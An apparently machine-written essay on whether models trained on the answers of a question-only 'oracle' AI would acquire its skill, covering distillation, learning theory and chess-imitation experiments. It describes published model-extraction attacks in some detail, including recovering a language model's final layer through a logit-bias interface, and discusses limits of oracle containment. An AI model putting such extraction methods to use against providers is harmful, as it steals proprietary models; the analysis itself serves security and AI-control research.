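# Training Imitator Models on the Answers of an Oracle AI

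## Why an oracle's answers might serve as training data

An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied the idea as a way to use a machine more intelligent than any human without letting it direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. They thought even this narrow design posed considerable challenges, and they focused on those of controlling the machine itself. Nobody has built a superintelligent oracle, so all the experimental evidence relevant to one comes from weaker systems.

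The restriction to answers appears to have a further benefit. An operator can hand over a finished result, or deliverable (a design, a proof, a program, a prediction), without revealing how the oracle found it. A hospital that receives the formula of a new antibiotic can treat patients with it, but can't use the formula to work out how to find another when bacteria become resistant to the first. If deliverables generally work like this, an operator could share the products of a dangerous ability widely without spreading the ability itself. A similar plan already appears in discussions of AI companies. In a reply in the forum thread *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, a commenter predicts that companies will keep their best models for internal use and release weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or "AI generated products".

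The objection comes from ordinary machine learning practice. A collection of ten thousand antibiotics, each paired with a description of the infection it treats, is also a dataset. Models are usually trained on such pairs of questions and answers, learning to produce the answer from the question. The people training the model don't need to understand the drugs or supply explanations of them. They need only enough pairs with some regularity that the model can learn.

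### Distillation

Training one model on another's answers is an older technique than today's language models. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published it in 2006 as "model compression". They wanted to replace an ensemble, a large group of models that vote or average their predictions, with one small network that takes little compute to run. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) reports that their small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

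Developers collect inputs, which don't need correct answers attached, run them through the large model, the teacher, and record its outputs. They then train the small model, the student, to give the same outputs for the same inputs. The student learns whatever function the teacher computes, so a perfect student would also repeat the teacher's mistakes.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called the method distillation and changed the form of the outputs. A classifier first computes a score zᵢ for each option, its logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

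qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T, the temperature, normally equals 1, and higher values flatten the distribution. A hard label is the bare answer. A soft label also gives the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the alternatives, and much of what the teacher has learned sits in those. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier may give a picture of a BMW a very small chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance of its showing a carrot. Ba and Caruana use logits of 30, 20 and 10 for a case of this shape, and with those numbers the labels come out as follows:

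| Option | Hard label | Soft label, T = 1 | Soft label, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.665 |
| Garbage truck | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.245 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.090 |

Suppose a student gives the BMW the right probability but swaps those of the garbage truck and the carrot, so that it rates BMWs closer to carrots than to garbage trucks. Training lowers a loss, here the cross-entropy H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the label and q is the student's output. The swap adds nothing to the loss against the hard label, because only the BMW's probability enters the sum. It adds about 0.0005 against the soft label at T = 1, which is too little to have much effect. At T = 10 it adds about 0.15, some three hundred times more, and training will correct it.

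The full loss that Hinton and colleagues recommend has two parts:

L = T² · H(p(T), q(T)) + λ · H(y, q(1))

Here p(T) and q(T) are the outputs of teacher and student at the raised temperature T, y is the correct answer where known, and λ is a weight, usually best kept low. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft labels, which shrink as 1/T² at high temperature. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1. For an imitator of an oracle, the second term of the loss would often be missing, since only the oracle would know y.

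On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a big network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when it was also trained to match the big network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. At first it missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned that the answer "3" never occurs. After they increased its bias toward answering "3" by a fixed amount, tuned on the test set, it got 98.6% of the threes right. It had learned to recognize a 3 from the big network's labels on other digits, which indicated when a digit looked somewhat like a 3.

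That result should concern anyone who relies on the difference between having answers to old problems and being able to solve new ones, but it depended entirely on soft labels. With hard labels, which are bare answers, a training set without threes contains no information about threes. In a speech recognition experiment in the same paper, a network trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy with hard labels and 57.0% with soft ones, while a network trained on all the data reached 58.9%. Training on the answers of an oracle that provides only deliverables is like training on hard labels.

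### Training on text

People who distil commercial language models today mostly have only the models' answers to train on. A language model writes a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Distillation in the technical sense of 2015 requires these probabilities, but the interfaces companies sell do not expose them, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in the newsletter Interconnects. The word is therefore now used in a different sense. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation, as now practised, consists of prompting a model for outputs that can serve as training data.

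A student can still learn much from an oracle's answers without seeing its probabilities. *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, puts the content of a hard label at no more than log N bits for a choice among N options, or about 3.3 bits for a digit. A program or a proof of several thousand tokens contains several thousand such choices. *On-Policy Distillation*, by Thinking Machines, adds that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so training on enough of it leads towards the same goal as training on the probabilities themselves. Withholding the probabilities makes training slower and more expensive, though how much more is a question for learning theory.

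An oracle's answers could be used at more than one stage of a language model's training. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model language, general knowledge and some ability to reason. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and a collection of the oracle's answers would most naturally be used at this stage. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already had in latent form, which is called elicitation, or it may add something new. The two are hard to tell apart from a test score, but the difference matters a good deal to an operator who wants to contain an ability.

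In reinforcement learning, the student makes its own attempts instead of imitating example answers. Each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Thinking Machines compare this to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns who won each game but not which move decided it. Besides providing example answers, an oracle can score the student's attempts if its operator lets people ask whether a given proof or program is correct. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists using a strong model as a grader among the known methods of unauthorised distillation.

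Reasoning traces are the step-by-step text that many models produce before their final answer. They are valuable as training data because they show how a model reached its answer as well as the answer itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies typically obscure traces for that reason, and people who want to copy a model work to extract them. A deliverable is roughly a model's output without the trace.

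### Parameters, behaviour and skill

Security researchers use the term "model extraction" for copying a model without the owner's permission by querying it. They usually assume the copier has black-box access, which means being able to submit inputs and see outputs but not look inside the model. An oracle's customers have this kind of access. However, "copying" can mean different things, some much harder to do than others.

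The most literal aim is to recover the oracle's parameters. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, explain why answers alone can't reveal the exact parameters of many common networks. In these networks, multiplying the weights leading into a neuron by a positive number c and dividing the weights leading out of it by c leaves every output unchanged. Countless different networks therefore give identical answers, so no series of questions can tell them apart. Some parameters can still be recovered, at least up to symmetries of this kind. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this for one layer of each of two OpenAI language models, for less than $20 in queries.

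A copier may instead want to reproduce the original model's behaviour, including its errors. Jagielski and colleagues call this fidelity and define it as the probability that the copy and the original give the same answer to an input from some chosen distribution. In the extreme case, the two agree on every possible input. Perfect fidelity is hard to reach even under generous conditions. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the original training data and settings, yet agreement still reached only 93.4%, because training both models involves randomness.

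Someone who collects an oracle's deliverables mostly wants its skill. The relevant measure is task accuracy, the probability that the student's answer is *correct*, whatever the teacher would have answered. Jagielski and colleagues rank this as the easiest of the goals, since the student need not reproduce the teacher's mistakes and may even do better. Any hope that deliverables won't let others copy the oracle's skill must therefore hold against the least demanding form of copying, and arguments that a perfect copy is impossible don't support it. The operator can take some comfort in the fact that task accuracy is defined over a fixed distribution of tasks, and the next problem that matters may look nothing like the ones collected. Also, where nobody can check an answer, the student's trainers have no target except the oracle's own output, including its mistakes.

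### Whether enough answers pass on the skill

People who expect an imitator to learn the oracle's skill can point out that the industry already depends on this kind of transfer. The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as an efficient way to move capabilities from one model to another, though the results depend partly on the number of outputs and the computing power available. Interconnects calls synthetic data, most of which comes from other models, arguably researchers' most useful method for day-to-day model improvement. It also says that a student model can surpass its teacher, and credits internal distillation for much of a period when Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was ahead of the larger Claude Opus.

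Training on an oracle's answers may also help a model learn a function that it can represent but that ordinary training fails to find. Ba and Caruana trained a wide network with a single hidden layer on 1.1 million labelled snippets of speech, and its error rate was 23.6%. They then replaced the labels with the logits of an ensemble of deeper networks and trained a similar wide network on the same snippets, which lowered the error rate to 20.0%. The network could have represented the better function, but training on the original labels had failed to find it. Likewise, an oracle's discoveries may take enormous ability to find, yet a much smaller model may be able to learn the pattern that connects ten thousand of them. The experiment cannot establish this for an oracle, because the ensemble's error rate was 18.5%, only about five percentage points below that of the network trained on the original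 labels, and it supplied logits rather than answers alone.

An oracle may, however, give too few answers to train an imitator. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, puts the usual fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. Thinking Machines report that a model with 8 billion parameters reached 60% on a mathematics competition after training on 400,000 prompts with answers that included reasoning, and estimate that 70% would take about 2 million. An oracle that released ten deliverables a day would need more than a century to produce 400,000. A commercial service with millions of users would produce that many within hours, so this argument applies only to an operator who keeps a tight query budget, the total number of questions that a person or group can put to the model.

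The variety of an oracle's answers makes the shortage of training data worse. Every MNIST image shows one of ten digits, whereas a year's output from an oracle might include a turbine blade design, a proof in number theory and a forecast of the wheat harvest, so only a small share of the question-answer pairs would be relevant to any one skill. An operator could not rely on this variety, though, because customers choose the questions, and a customer who wanted a training set would ask for ten thousand turbine blade designs.

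A student may also learn poorly from a teacher far more capable than itself. Thinking Machines compares this to a novice watching a grandmaster, who shows excellent moves in positions that the novice will rarely reach. A student that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes has no examples of how to recover, and it drifts further off course with each step. Christiano argues more generally in *Against mimicry* that when a system cannot match what it imitates, the outcome depends on how it approximates the target, which the instruction to imitate doesn't specify. Experimenters have observed a capacity gap, a difference in ability beyond which a stronger teacher stops producing a better student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), small students tended to learn better from small teachers and large students from large ones. Lambert reports that the builders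 of open reasoning datasets have had great trouble using the strongest models as teachers, and he thinks that data without the reasoning text would be very hard to train on.

The gap is not necessarily a fixed barrier. In the 2025 experiments, small models that had specialised in mathematics were less affected by it, which led the researchers to suspect that the others lacked background knowledge. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap exists but questions whether the usual tests reflect the conditions under which people use such models. An oracle would lie far outside the range of either study, so we can only guess whether the gap would keep widening.

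The strongest sceptic is Beren (2026), who works on models at the AI company Zyphra. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren argues that teacher outputs give a student a good start, but that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one reasoning model this way without any examples from a teacher. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* that success-or-failure scores suit models that can discover better behaviour themselves, and detailed teacher supervision is better suited to compressing that behaviour into a smaller model.

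This is a persuasive account of where present models get their abilities, but it does not help the operator of an oracle much. Beren also says that reinforcement learning can build on a relatively weak signal. If so, a student may need only enough of the oracle's answers to succeed occasionally, and could then improve through practice. The million-example datasets would then overstate how many answers a copier has to collect. That route is open wherever answers are easy to check, as with programs and formal proofs. But testing a new drug requires a clinical trial, and checking a twenty-year forecast takes twenty years. In such fields the student would have little besides the oracle's answers to learn from, so the number of answers would matter far more.

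## Theory: how many answers determine the skill behind them

A student that learns only from an oracle's answers must work out which rule produced them. A rule here is any fixed way of getting from questions to answers, so skill at designing turbine blades counts as one even if nobody could write it down. The student starts with a set of candidate rules, and each of the oracle's answers eliminates the candidates that give a different answer to the same question. Learning theorists ask how many answers it takes to eliminate all the bad candidates.

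### Answers to random questions

For a finite collection of rules, the lecture notes *PAC Learning*, from the Indian Institute of Science, give a number of answers that is always enough:

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

H is the set of candidate rules, |H| is the number of rules in it, ln is the natural logarithm, and n is the number of question-answer pairs. ε is the share of new questions the student may get wrong, and δ is the risk that an unlucky draw of questions leaves it with a worse rule than that. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

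The proof bounds the chance that a bad rule, one that gets more than a fraction ε of questions wrong, matches all the oracle's answers. A bad rule matches the oracle on one random question with probability below 1 − ε, and on all n independent questions with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them matches every answer is at most |H| · e^(−εn). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for n gives the formula.

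A rule that can be described in one million bits is about the size of a 125-kilobyte computer program. There are 2^1,000,000 descriptions of that length, so ln|H| is about 693,147. With ε and δ both at 0.01, ln(1/δ) adds only 4.6, and n comes to about 69 million answers. Lowering the risk δ to one in a million adds only 921 answers, but raising the allowed error rate ε to 10% reduces n to 6.9 million. Collecting 69 million answers would take 19,000 years at ten a day, or ten weeks at a million a day.

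The operator can't treat 69 million as a safety limit, because the formula gives a number of answers that is sufficient, and the student may need far fewer. The proof counts the risk from each bad rule separately, but many of these rules may be near-copies that the same answers eliminate. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) cites a proof that the number of random examples a learner needs depends instead on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of questions for which the rules in H supply every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "this alloy cracks above t degrees", one for each value of t, but their dimension is 1, because no such rule makes the alloy crack at the lower of two temperatures and stay intact at the higher, so a student can learn the right one from a modest number of tests.

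The formula also depends on conditions that an imitator may not meet. The questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as those the student will face later. H must contain the oracle's rule, which is doubtful if the oracle is much larger than the student. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows that distillation may take many examples when no rule available to the student matches the teacher perfectly. The student must also find a rule that fits all the answers, which can be much harder than collecting them.

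### Counting bits

The operator would like to know a number of answers below which copying is impossible, and a counting argument provides one. An answer of b bits can take 2^b values, so n answers can form at most 2^(bn) different sequences. If the oracle's rule could be any of 2^k rules, the student can single it out only if each rule produces a different sequence. So bn must be at least k, and n at least k/b. This holds however the student chooses its questions, even if each one depends on earlier answers. For the million-bit rule, the minimum is 50,000 answers at 20 bits each, or one million if the oracle answers only yes or no.

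The difference between 50,000 and 69 million comes from how many candidate rules each answer eliminates. Most candidate rules may agree about a random question, and then its answer eliminates few of them. If instead every wrong rule had only a 2^(−b) chance of matching each answer, about k/b answers would be enough.

The minimum number of answers is very low when each answer is long. Carlini and colleagues put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, so each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, and a program of 3,000 tokens can carry up to 50,000. Twenty such programs could in principle identify a rule that takes a million bits to specify. Real programs carry much less, because most of their tokens are predictable from the others, but even at one bit per token the minimum is only 334 programs. A limit on the number of answers therefore doesn't limit the information an operator gives away unless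 the length of the answers is also limited.

The minimum also applies only to finding the exact rule, which an imitator rarely needs. Determining an alloy's cracking temperature to one part in ten billion takes 33 bits, but determining it to within 1% takes fewer than seven.

### What the student already knows

In both calculations, k stood for the length of the rule's description, but it should count only the part of the description that the student lacks. A language model that has read the chemistry literature doesn't have to learn from the oracle that carbon forms four bonds.

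A small change to the formula accounts for this. Suppose the student gives each rule h a prior probability P(h) before it sees any answers, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Dividing the permitted risk δ among the rules in proportion to P(h), instead of equally, replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). The lower a rule's prior probability, the more answers the student needs to learn it. In bits, the missing knowledge is k = log₂(1/P(h)).

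| Bits the student lacks | Random answers that suffice (ε = δ = 0.01) | Minimum at 20 bits per answer | Minimum at 1 bit per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 69 million | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 694,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 70,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

A student that already has 99% of the million bits therefore needs about a hundredth as many answers. In the extreme case, the ability is already latent in the student and training only has to elicit it, which may explain why very small fine-tuning sets sometimes work.

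No operator can set a safe number of answers on this basis, because that would require knowing how much every possible student lacks, including students nobody has built yet. Open models improve, journals publish, and other companies' systems answer questions too. Each of these lowers k without anyone querying the oracle, so a limit that was safe when the operator set it may be too high a year later, and answers already released can't be recalled. Carlini and colleagues cite a similar, small-scale case from Zanella-Béguelin and others, in which the model was a public pre-trained network with a private final layer. The attackers had to extract only that layer, because they could download the rest.

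### Choosing the questions

So far the student has mostly taken whatever questions came up, but an oracle's customers choose theirs. In *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, Zhu (2012) compares three ways of choosing examples for a rule with a single threshold, like the alloy that cracks above t degrees. After n tests at random temperatures, the error is around 1/n. A learner who picks each temperature can halve the remaining interval every time, so the error falls to about 1/2^n. After twenty tests, the error is about 5% with random temperatures and about one in a million with chosen ones. A teacher who already knows t needs two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above.

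*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) sets out a theory of the questions a learner can ask. In a membership query, the learner picks an input and asks whether it belongs to the hidden set. The answer gives one bit. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the reply either confirms it or gives a counterexample, an input on which the rule is wrong. An oracle's customer could ask something much like an equivalence query by submitting a program and requesting a case in which it fails.

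Angluin describes an efficient algorithm that uses both kinds of query to learn any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string symbol by symbol and then accepts or rejects it. The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Angluin and Kharitonov (1991) point out in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that without chosen questions, predicting what such a machine will do is as hard as some apparently intractable problems in cryptography. An operator who answers any question customers ask may therefore reveal a rule that they could not feasibly have learned from random examples.

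Choosing which questions to ask does not always help this much. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and the student may only ask of each compound whether it is the one. Ten bits are enough to identify the compound, but Angluin's analysis of this kind of problem shows that the student may need 999 questions, because each "no" eliminates only one candidate. A student that calls every compound useless will be right 99.9% of the time, which meets a 1% error target, but it will not have found the compound that works. When successes are rare, a student can have a low average error without having learned any of the skill.

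The 999 questions should not reassure operators much, though, because that number comes from asking for verdicts, and oracles supply discoveries. Angluin notes that one query of another type would reveal the hidden item at once, because the reply must include a member of the hidden set that the learner's proposal left out. Similarly, a customer who asks for a compound that kills the bacterium receives the compound.

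Goldman and Kearns studied how few examples are enough to identify a rule when a teacher who knows the rule chooses them. They define the teaching dimension of a class of rules as the smallest number of examples that lets the teacher single out any rule in the class, with the examples chosen separately for each rule. Suppose a manufacturing process works only when each of d settings is within a certain range. The working settings form a box in d dimensions, and the teaching dimension of such boxes is 2 + 2d. The teacher shows two opposite corners of the box, where the process works, and 2d failures one step outside it, one for each face. With ten settings, 22 examples identify the box exactly, no matter how many values each setting can take.

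The teaching dimension is also a lower limit on the number of membership queries a learner needs to be able to identify any rule in the class. A customer who doesn't know the rule usually has to ask more questions than a teacher would have to answer, but the customer could ask the oracle to do the teaching. An operator who screens out explanations might well allow a request for "the 22 test results that best show where this process works", because the answer would contain only results.

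The compounds also show how much the number of examples needed can depend on what the student already knows. If the student thinks that perhaps none of the 1,000 works, the class contains one more rule, and the teacher must show all 1,000 failures to establish that none does. If the student knows from a textbook that exactly one works, a single example identifies it. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a class has the largest teaching dimension possible for its size, removing one particular rule reduces the dimension to 1.

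### Solving for a model's parameters

When the student knows what form the rule takes, it may be able to calculate the rule outright. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with models on commercial prediction services. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a standard method of sorting cases into two classes. For an input x made up of d numbers, the model returns the probability

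p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

where w is a list of d weights and β is a constant. Rearranged, this becomes w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p)). Anyone who sees p can compute the right-hand side, so each answer provides one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. With d + 1 answers to suitably different inputs, school algebra recovers the whole model.

The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data went into training the model. On Amazon's service, the researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. Complete extraction took 278 to 1,485 queries and cost $0.03 to $0.15. The same approach worked on small neural networks, but it required more queries because their equations aren't linear.

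Tramèr and colleagues then repeated the extraction using only the class labels, without the probabilities. For two-class models, this took about 50 times as many queries. That is roughly what we would expect from counting bits, since one high-precision probability can hold as much information as several dozen yes-or-no answers. At Amazon's prices of the time, the increase would have raised the average cost from less than a cent to about 20 cents, so extraction would still have been cheap.

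| Target | Queries when answers include probabilities | Queries without them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9% agreement) | 108,200 (about 99% agreement) | Tramèr and colleagues |
| One token's score in a language model | 0.25 | 3.7 | Carlini and colleagues |

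The last row comes from an attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models. A language model condenses its input text into a list of h numbers, its hidden state, and its last layer multiplies that list by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. In current models, h is a few thousand and l is tens of thousands or more. All the model's possible score lists therefore lie in a space of only h dimensions, just as all the points on a flat sheet of paper lie in a plane. If an attacker collects somewhat more than h lists, the later ones are weighted sums of the earlier ones, and the attacker can find h by counting the lists collected before this starts. A standard matrix decomposition then yields W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

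No commercial service showed the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias to any token's score. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fixed reference token, and subtracted the bias. They repeated this until they had covered the vocabulary. Recovering the final layer cost $4 for the model ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they measured h for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

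OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack to them. The attack costs about ten times less when a user can set a bias and see probabilities in the same query, so preventing users from combining the two helps. Hiding the probabilities but keeping the bias raises the number of queries per score from 0.25 to 3.7. Removing the bias blocks the attack in this form, although Carlini and colleagues think that other settings, such as the temperature, might leak the same information. They see no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, because the layers beneath it are not linear.

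These attacks would not work on an oracle that hands over only deliverables, because it offers neither probabilities nor a bias setting. But the attacks show how little data an attacker needs when the target has a simple known structure, and language models may have more structure than their size suggests. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of a model's logits, with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations. In a wide range of modern models, weighted sums of a few rows approximated the others. The researchers could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

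The number of rows required is the rank of the table. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same researchers proved that an efficient algorithm can copy any model of approximately low rank if it can query the logits. A simplified version, run on a very small model trained on children's stories, produced readable sentences. The proof doesn't quite apply to real models, because it requires the approximation error to fall faster than some high power of the rank. In the model they measured, the error fell only as the rank to the power 0.1, so halving it would require increasing the rank about a thousandfold. The algorithm also needs logits, and the researchers point out that some models of rank 2 probably can't be learned efficiently from random samples of their text.

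### Rules that no feasible learner can find

Those rank-2 models can be hard to learn even when the answers contain enough information, because they can encode a puzzle called noisy parity. Someone secretly picks a subset of the positions in a 100-bit string. For each random string, the learner is told whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some of these answers, say one in ten, are wrong. The subset takes only 100 bits to describe, and a modest number of answers almost certainly determines it. Simple algebra would find the subset if every answer were correct, but researchers know no efficient method that works despite the errors, and they widely believe that none exists.

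The puzzle becomes easy again if the learner can choose the questions. The learner asks about two strings that differ in one position. Apart from errors, the answers differ exactly when that position belongs to the secret subset. Repeating the test with enough pairs averages out the errors.

Some rules are infeasible to learn from answers even when the learner chooses the questions. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to turn any one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, into a family of pseudorandom functions, each determined by a short secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, nobody using a feasible amount of computing can tell it apart from a function whose values are completely random, even after seeing its values at inputs they chose.

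With a 128-bit key, |H| is 2^128, and for ε = δ = 0.01 the sample-size formula gives about 9,300 answers. Any key that fits those answers will almost certainly predict at least 99% of the rest. But finding one that fits may mean searching through 2^128 keys, which no computer could finish, and even a billion more answers would not help.

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant found the same barrier in much simpler classes of rules, including logical formulas, finite automata and simplified neural networks with few layers. They proved that an efficient method for learning any of these classes from examples could also be used to break the RSA cryptosystem and factor certain large numbers. The result holds whatever form the learner's own rule takes, even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing.

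Their reasoning fits an oracle closely. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each encrypted message and its original form a question-answer pair for the rule "decrypt this". If she could learn the rule from these pairs, the cryptosystem would be useless. Yet the rule is short, and quick to apply for anyone who has the key. Angluin and Kharitonov went further and let the learner choose encrypted messages for an oracle to decrypt. On standard assumptions, some cryptosystems withstand this, and the learner still can't decrypt the next message. Choosing the questions therefore doesn't make logical formulas and several other classes learnable.

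### Whether useful skills are like this

If an oracle's skill resembled decryption, its operator could publish answers for ever without giving the skill away. Factoring large numbers may be close to such a skill. Suppose an oracle released ten million large numbers with their factors. Anyone can already produce such pairs by multiplying large primes, and this unlimited supply has not so far given anyone a fast way to factor. More generally, an operator gives little away by releasing answers to problems that people can construct from the solutions, provided the released problems are of the same kind as the ones people can construct.

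The theorem would not protect this oracle, because Kearns and Valiant assume that no efficient way to factor exists, and an oracle with a fast general method would refute that assumption. Their proof covers oracles whose advantage is a secret, such as a private key. An oracle that surpasses people in chemistry or engineering presumably has better methods, and no theorem shows that good methods are hard to learn from the answers they produce. The hardness results also show only that no efficient learner succeeds with every rule in a class, so a particular useful rule may still be easy to learn.

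There is also direct evidence that many useful skills are unlike decryption. An efficient learner can't do even slightly better than guessing on a cryptographic rule, however many examples it has seen. Models trained on examples already do much better than guessing at writing programs, and designers of drugs and machines make progress by studying earlier designs. Similar problems in these fields often have similar solutions, whereas a good cipher turns two nearly identical messages into unrelated strings. If the oracle resembles today's systems, much of its own skill came from training, which shows that such skill can be learned. But that training may have used far more computing power than the imitator has, and feedback that the deliverables don't include.

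An imitator may still be unable to learn everything. Angluin and Kharitonov cite a theorem by Schapire that turns a slight advantage over guessing into high accuracy, but only if the advantage holds for every possible distribution of questions, including one made up entirely of the hardest. An imitator that solves the easy problems and guesses at the rest doesn't meet that condition. If the oracle reaches some of its answers through long searches, the link between those questions and answers may look random to anyone who can't repeat the search.

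An operator who relies on unlearnability has to assume that the valuable part of the oracle's skill looks like noise to every feasible student, including students that know the field well and can practise by themselves. The copier only has to assume that its training method can find some regularity in the skill, and that later questions will resemble the ones it collected. The copier's assumption seems safer for most practical skills, but it may hold for only part of the skill. For example, an imitator might correctly answer the 95% of questions that resemble earlier ones but fail on the 5% for which people needed an oracle.

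## Experiments with superhuman teachers in chess and protein structure

Chess engines and protein structure predictors already produce answers that no person can match, without explaining them. Researchers have trained new models on millions of these answers and tested them on questions mostly absent from the training data. These experiments are the closest existing evidence of how much of an oracle's skill an imitator would acquire and which questions it would still get wrong.

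### Learning chess from Stockfish

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, chooses its moves by searching through a very large number of possible moves and replies and evaluating the resulting positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a neural network could learn from these evaluations to play well without searching.

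The training data came from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning for each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion labels. This would take a single processor 24 years, but the work is easy to divide among many processors. The labels contain only the final estimates, with no record of the search that produced them.

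Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, the network predicts which of 128 equal bands contains Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance, without examining the opponent's replies. They tested the networks in a tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles, of which only 1.33% started from a position in the training data.

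| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

These are Elo ratings, on which a player rated 400 points higher can expect to score about 91% against the weaker one. The largest student is rated 412 points below its teacher, so it would lose most of their games even though it solves nearly as many puzzles. Strong chess players who analysed the student's games found that most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder. A game requires dozens of good moves in a row, and one bad move can lose it. An imitator of an oracle could have the same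 weakness in any task with many steps.

Against human opponents on Lichess, the largest student reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. We can't compare this rating with the teacher's 2711, which came from games against a different group of opponents. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings run high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Stockfish also chose some of the student's moves. When the student rated each of its top five moves more than 99% likely to win, it tended to switch between winning plans, so the researchers' program played Stockfish's preferred move instead.

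### What affected the student's strength

The amount of data mattered a good deal. With labels from only 10,000 games (about 17 million moves), networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. With 100,000 games or more, this stopped, and larger datasets and larger networks both gave better results. The advantage of the largest network is less certain, because *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a separate set of chess models, rated the same three students against Stockfish and put the 136-million-parameter network at 2584 and the 270-million-parameter network at 2505.

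An oracle's customer would usually get one recommended answer, without ratings of the alternatives. Ruoss and colleagues tested a similar case by training a network only on Stockfish's best move in each position. When they gave each small network 40 million labels, the one trained on best moves was about 250 Elo points weaker than those trained on winning chances, so it could expect to score about a fifth of the points in games against them. The best move alone doesn't show whether the second-best was nearly as good or disastrous. The researchers suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap. Releasing only the best answer therefore slows an imitator down, but in a separate test with more data, the network trained on best moves still solved 66% of the chess puzzles.

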